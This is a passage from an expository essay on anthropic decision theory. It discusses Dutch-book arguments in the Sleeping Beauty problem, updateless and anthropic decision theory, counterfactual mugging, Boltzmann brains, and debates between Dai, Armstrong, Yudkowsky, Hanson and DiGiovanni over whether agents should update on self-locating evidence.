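The last row of the table, EDT with 50% credence, agrees with the plan in both columns. In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs published a general argument that seems to support this combination. It concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, "halfers" keep their credence in heads at 1/2 on waking, and "thirders" lower it to 1/3, as SIA requires. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday the sleeper takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening she takes another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so she loses 5 either way.

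A halfer who follows CDT accepts all of these bets. A halfer who follows EDT turns down the second because she expects to take it twice on tails, which makes her expected payoff 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. A thirder who follows CDT also turns it down, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. Briggs proved that these last two combinations are safe from Dutch books in general. Both agents accept a bet when the sum over worlds of (prior probability × number of awakenings × payoff) is positive. The thirder accounts for the number of awakenings in her credences, while the halfer who follows EDT accounts for it by counting her own acts. A thirder who follows EDT does both, so she counts the awakenings twice, and Briggs gave a Dutch book against her.

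Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that the proof assumes the agent has the same information every time she wakes. In his counterexample she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the first awakening. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bets, with their net results, are

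| | Tuesday is grey | Tuesday is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, offered on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2, offered in every white or black room | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She accepts the first bet because its expected value is +1. Now she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3, and halfers and thirders agree on this, since no possible world contains more than one white awakening. For a causal decision theorist the second bet is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and she refuses. An evidential decision theorist reasons that black and white rooms are exactly alike for the purposes of the bet, so if she accepts here she also accepts in a black room. She calculates

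(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4

and accepts, and she will do the same in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2. Her evidence has removed the one possibility in which accepting in a black room would cost her money, black then grey, so she counts the black-room bets only where they win.

She could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference, such as a bad ear. And the Dutch book only has to work in some cases, for instance where a brain examination has shown that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions.

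The people with marbles are in much the same position. Tony and his neighbour have different evidence, since each knows only their own marble, but they probably reason alike. Tony has no halfer credence available, because even the minimal-reference-class rule gives him 90%. If he follows EDT and regards his choice as evidence of his neighbour's, he will accept separate bets with losses of up to 81. Conitzer also describes a version in which two people replace the two awakenings, bet from a shared account and lose no memories. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, they are certain to lose 2 between them. He is more cautious about calling these two irrational, since rational people can reach bad results together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, though, these two share a goal, which is to have as much money in the account as possible.

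## Choosing by the prior: updateless and anthropic decision theory, and the case for updating

Sharing the credit and pairing each decision theory with suitable credences both make the copy's calculation agree with the sleeper's. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) instead uses only the sleeper's calculation.

### The updateless rule

The dilemma was an argument for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had already developed. The *Timeline of decision theory* traces an early form of UDT to a mailing-list message of March 2006. Dai published the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's post. Shortly before the dilemma appeared, he wrote that puzzles about anthropic reasoning had led him to UDT.

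McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a sum over possible histories of the world:

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a history, U(E) is the value the agent gives that history, and M(f, E) is her prior probability that E happens if her decision algorithm follows f. She picks the policy with the highest total. When she observes X, she does what that policy prescribes for X, without updating the probabilities.

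In the paperclip version, "Yes if green" totals the sleeper's −1 and "No if green" totals 0, so a copy in a green room says "No". She doesn't have to guess what the other copies will do, because they run the same algorithm on the same input.

McAllister's formula follows a revision that Dai made in February 2010. Under the original theory, an agent chose an answer only for the observation it had received. That is enough for the green rooms, but not if the experimenter puts one copy in a green room and one in a red room and pays them only if their answers differ. An agent who considers green by itself cannot settle which answer the other copy will give, but one who chooses the whole policy can settle on "Yes in green, No in red".

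Despite its name, updateless decision theory (UDT) lets an agent use evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent states the probability of red before each draw and scores points for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to answer 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. Similarly, a UDT agent with a green marble will guess "mostly green" in a private bet like Ape in the coat's. She would also use a pocket calculator if she found one in the green room. If every copy can work out the digit of pi, the policy of answering "Yes" if it is a 1 is worth +0.5 paperclips, which is better than refusing. Her room's colour can't help in this way, because everyone the experimenter asks has seen green.

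Dai left a large gap by not specifying the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that gives his agent probabilities for mathematical facts. The digit of pi is such a fact, so one of the two populations is logically impossible, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an impossibility to have a 50% chance. The problem doesn't arise with an ordinary coin.

### Counting worlds that the evidence rules out

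The drawback of choosing this way is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Now paying will only cost her $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse, although they would have seen the value of agreeing in advance. A UDT agent pays because the policy would have benefited her on tails, even though she knows the coin landed heads.

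In *SUDT* (2014), which sets out a simplified version of UDT, Benja Fallenstein classes Psy-Kosh's problem as a "probably counterfactual mugging". In Fallenstein's version, there are a million people and a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. Omega questions everybody if the coin lands heads and one person picked at random if it lands tails, and the world survives if the answers match the coin. The best policy is to say "tails", which saves the world 999 times in 1,000. But anyone Omega questions can infer that heads is now about a thousand times as likely as tails, and may be tempted to say "heads". Saying "tails" is still right because it saves the world whenever the coin lands tails, even though being questioned makes that outcome very improbable.

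The same is true of Tony. Here is the value of "everyone with a green marble says Yes" in the paperclip version, divided by which marble he draws.

| | Mostly green bucket | Mostly red bucket | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony draws green | 0.45 × 1 = +0.45 | 0.05 × (−3) = −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Tony draws red | 0.05 × 1 = +0.05 | 0.45 × (−3) = −1.35 | −1.30 |

The whole table adds up to −1, the planner's figure. Tony has drawn green, so if he updates, he crosses out the bottom row and divides the top row by its 50% probability, which gives +0.60. The dispute over updating is about whether he should cross out the bottom row.

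Fallenstein argues that Tony's reasoning affects the outcome even in the bottom row, where nobody asks him anything, because whoever does get the question reasons as he does and reaches the same conclusion. This argument, like the +0.60, depends on his choice being linked to theirs. Fallenstein accepts that updating is right for anyone who wants to know what the world is probably like, and objects only to using the result in the expected-value calculation. Tony can therefore be a UDT agent and still have 90% credence that the bucket is mostly green.

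### Probabilities turned into values

A UDT agent must assign a value to every possible history, including those she will later know to be false. Dai concluded from this that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". His example was the presumptuous philosopher, Bostrom's objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA). In it, two theories of the universe fit the data equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers. A follower of SIA is almost certain of the second theory and sees no need for the experiment that would decide between them.

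Dai supposed that the experiment costs a dollar, and that if people skip it and the first theory is true, a power plant designed on the second will explode and kill someone. A UDT agent still gives the two theories even odds, but she notes that her algorithm makes this choice a trillion times as often if the second theory is true. Skipping the experiment therefore saves a dollar for each of a trillion people if the second theory is true, and kills one person if the first is. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, and no one has to decide how likely they are to live in the larger universe to answer it.

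Armstrong finds the same thing in the Sleeping Beauty problem. At each awakening, Beauty may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds the winnings of the two awakenings that follow tails, the policy of buying is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x, so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she averages them, it is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, so she should pay up to half a pound. These are the prices expected of a thirder and a halfer, but both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for heads.

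In the deciders problem, a change of values reverses the answer. Suppose that only the deciders get anything out of the donation; Armstrong imagines that the others never see the photographs of grateful children. A person who might be a decider then calculates beforehand

- "yea": 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455
- "nay": 0.5 × 0.1 × $700 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $700 = $350

and "yea" wins. The sums are exactly half of the $910 and $700 that a decider gets by updating, because each person has an even chance of being a decider. Someone who gives no weight to the cases where he isn't one has in effect updated already, and his plan and his later choice agree. But cousin_it's ten people want to help children, who benefit just as much from a donation whoever decides on it. By those values the answer is "nay".

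This gives opponents of UDT a way to restate their view. A commenter on Dai's post didn't care at all about worlds that contradicted what he had observed, and remarked that he might as well have updated. A reader of *SUDT* made a similar point about counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein gave two reasons for resisting this view. The first was a personal reaction, since Fallenstein imagined being a merely possible mind whose choice affected the real world, and still cared about that world. The second was that some choices determine whether the chooser exists. The agent's decision then depends on the value she assigns to worlds without her, and ordinary updating has no counterpart to that value. The second reason shows that updating differs from changing one's values, even though both give the same answer in Tony's case.

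In the discussion of *SUDT*, Dai said he was no longer certain that UDT, his own theory, handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT seems incompatible with selfishness. If someone copies a UDT agent, both copies will value copy 1 to the same degree, whereas two copies of an ordinary selfish human would each put themselves first.

### Armstrong's linked decisions

Armstrong arrived at anthropic decision theory (ADT) through UDT. He wrote on LessWrong that he had spent three weeks looking for a new theory of anthropics before realising that UDT already contained one. He also withdrew his argument for SIA that involved agents being created and destroyed. That argument worked like the version of the deciders problem in which only deciders count, and it did not cover cases like Psy-Kosh's, where the people who don't decide still care what happens.

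Under ADT's principle of consistency, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. Neither exception applies in the green rooms, because the copies remember the evening before and want what the sleeper wanted. She can therefore commit them to "No".

For agents who share no earlier self, such as the people with marbles, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. For two similar reasoners, "We will answer alike" is self-confirming, but "We will answer differently" is not, because both would reason from it in the same way and give the same answer. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do likewise, and then maximises expected value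 using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. In the green rooms, each world has a probability of 50%, so everyone says "No" and the linking holds.

The linking ensures that they all agree, but they could just as well all use 90% and say "Yes". The "No" comes from Armstrong's stipulation about probabilities, which he bases on the argument from consistency. The stipulation also fits copies better than it fits Tony. Armstrong explains non-anthropic probabilities as those of an outsider who doesn't exist in any of the worlds, but an outsider who heard about Tony's marble would give the mostly green bucket a probability of 90%. To get the planner's answer, ADT has to use the probabilities from before the draw, which makes it the same theory as UDT. Armstrong says something close to this when he calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT. He says that following ADT brings certain gains, but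 doesn't claim that it is the ideal theory.

### Boltzmann brains

Yudkowsky's worry about giving up anthropic updates goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that the universe may be mostly disorder, and that our orderly part arose as a chance fluctuation. Because small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, such a universe would contain far more Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, than brains that evolved on planets. Most Boltzmann brains would last for about one thought and experience something like static on a television screen.

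The natural reply is that your experience is orderly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if you were a Boltzmann brain, but this reply relies on an anthropic update. In a large enough chaos, some brain has exactly your experience, just as some copy always sees green. If you only rule out worlds in which nobody has your experience, its orderliness isn't evidence against the chaos, and Yudkowsky thought the chaos hypothesis was also simpler. He admitted that believing it wasn't quite a contradiction, but he wouldn't believe it because that would mean giving up science and induction.

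Dai replied that an AI running UDT wouldn't conclude that it was a Boltzmann brain or that it wasn't, because it is always both. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts the same idea more briefly: "You're all your copies at once." Such an agent can ask where her choice makes a difference. A Boltzmann brain that decides to see a dentist will dissolve before it can phone one. Its history has the same value under every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Nearly all the value the agent can affect lies with the copies on planets, so she should make the appointment.

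This works as practical advice for anyone whose aims take longer than a moment. An agent who cared only about how pleasant each passing thought was would still have to plan for the Boltzmann brains. The advice also doesn't settle what anyone should expect next. One reason Yudkowsky gave for not yet moving to UDT outright was that it couldn't be interpreted as advice about what to believe, so it left the anthropic questions open.

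### Whether the later choice must follow the plan

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2009 that game theory is full of time-inconsistent choices, and that it was a huge leap to blame this one on anthropic updating before trying the usual remedies. Dai answered that he blamed Bayesian updating in general. They discussed a game in which A can cheat B, and B can then punish A at some loss to himself. B would like to commit to punishing, but once A has cheated he would rather avoid the loss. A UDT agent in B's place punishes anyway, because A's choice whether to cheat may have depended on what he predicted B would do. But A can be equally stubborn and cheat whatever he predicts, expecting B to foresee this and give up. Dai acknowledged that UDT removes the inconsistency but allows more possible equilibria. Hanson thought it odd to announce a solution that left out games with several players,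 where the ordinary cases arise.

Hanson's examples show that a plan and a choice can conflict without anyone having reasoned badly. The conflict in the green rooms is harder to excuse because the sleeper and all her copies want the same paperclips, so nobody has an opponent. The same reply applies to another commenter, who thought consistency across copies was too much to demand because two copies playing a game against each other should both try to win. Copies in such a game should try to win, but they want different things, so Armstrong's principle exempts them.

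DiGiovanni gives the fullest case for letting an agent's choice differ from her earlier plan, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He discusses bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but his argument also applies here. If the sleeper can bind her copies to refuse the deal before the experiment, she should, since she has nothing to update on and the deal is worth −$20. If she didn't, a copy in a green room should act on her 90% credence. An agent chooses among the actions open to her now, with the beliefs she has now. He doesn't count it as an objection that a combination of choices looks bad from an earlier standpoint, because the agent no longer occupies that standpoint. He says the world in which the coin fell the other way "simply doesn't exist", so he would have Tony cross out the bottom row of the table. He also accepts the double counting that follows for EDT, because he thinks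 the likelihood of a world and the number of choices linked to one's own are separate considerations and both matter.

DiGiovanni denies that beliefs have to be justified by how well they guide bets. Someone who made only one decision in their life would have no series of bets to lose, but would still have reason to form beliefs carefully. He also argues that it would be strange to adjust one's credences to fit one's decision theory. A person undecided between CDT and EDT would have to update by some intermediate amount, and then revise her view of the coin if she became less altruistic. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people contort their beliefs to bet a certain way "instead of just, you know, betting that way".

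One of DiGiovanni's cases counts against Yudkowsky's advice not to update. Ten people enter a room, and a coin is tossed. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket; on tails, all ten do. Everyone in red may take a bet that pays $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails (DiGiovanni leaves the prize as a variable). Suppose one of the ten cares only about her own money. Beforehand, the policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $6 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.20 to her, so she plans to refuse. If she sees her red jacket and updates, her credence in heads falls to 1/11, the bet is worth about −$0.36, and she refuses as planned. If she keeps her credence at 50%, she expects to gain $2.50 and accepts, so here she breaks her plan by not updating. A UDT agent refuses too, because she goes by the policy's value of −$0.20. The case is therefore an objection to keeping one's credences fixed, but not to choosing by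 policy.

DiGiovanni also offers a positive argument for the anthropic update. If "I" refers to a first-person perspective, and nothing indicates whose it is, it is equally likely to be any observer's. One commenter complained that he grants some merit to the opposite view, on which I was bound to be the person I am, and then assumes his own. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and argues that nothing rationally constrains purely self-locating credences, except perhaps the laws of probability. If so, a copy is free to accept or reject the 18/20 figure behind her 90% credence, but Tony isn't free to reject his, because he got his marble in a physical draw.

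Dai raised a different objection in the comments. Agents who foresee such conflicts will make themselves updateless, and their descendants will inherit this, so almost everyone who ever makes a choice will be updateless. Dai asked whether it would be odd for the correct way to reason to be one that hardly anybody uses. DiGiovanni didn't think so, because those agents had predecessors who bound them and he has none. Dai then asked which prior a person should bind himself to. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves now to become updateless at some later date, using his current beliefs as the prior. When that date comes, he might reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and that only an accident of history stopped him. Dai asked why he shouldn't then use the prior he had at fifteen. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the fifteen-year-old's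 perspective, which isn't his. The question is awkward for UDT too. The sleeper's prior is obvious because the story starts the evening before, but people outside thought experiments have no obvious starting point from which to take a prior.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the dispute matter less by describing updateless choice as something like cooperation with one's past self, which is separate from decision theory but leads to the same recommendations. A copy could then agree with DiGiovanni that "Yes" has the higher expected value and still say "No", much as people keep promises that have become inconvenient. Abram Demski, who wrote *Coherent Care* with some friends in mind who still doubt UDT, defends UDT's appeal but denies that it is the perfect decision theory.

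DiGiovanni returned to the subject in March 2026 with *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He objects to using a verdict about what to do to justify a principle for making decisions. The objection applies to anyone who rejects updating merely because "No" seems the right answer in a green room. But Yudkowsky could start from the principle that a rational agent's plan and later choice agree, so a defender of updating has to reject that principle directly, as DiGiovanni does.
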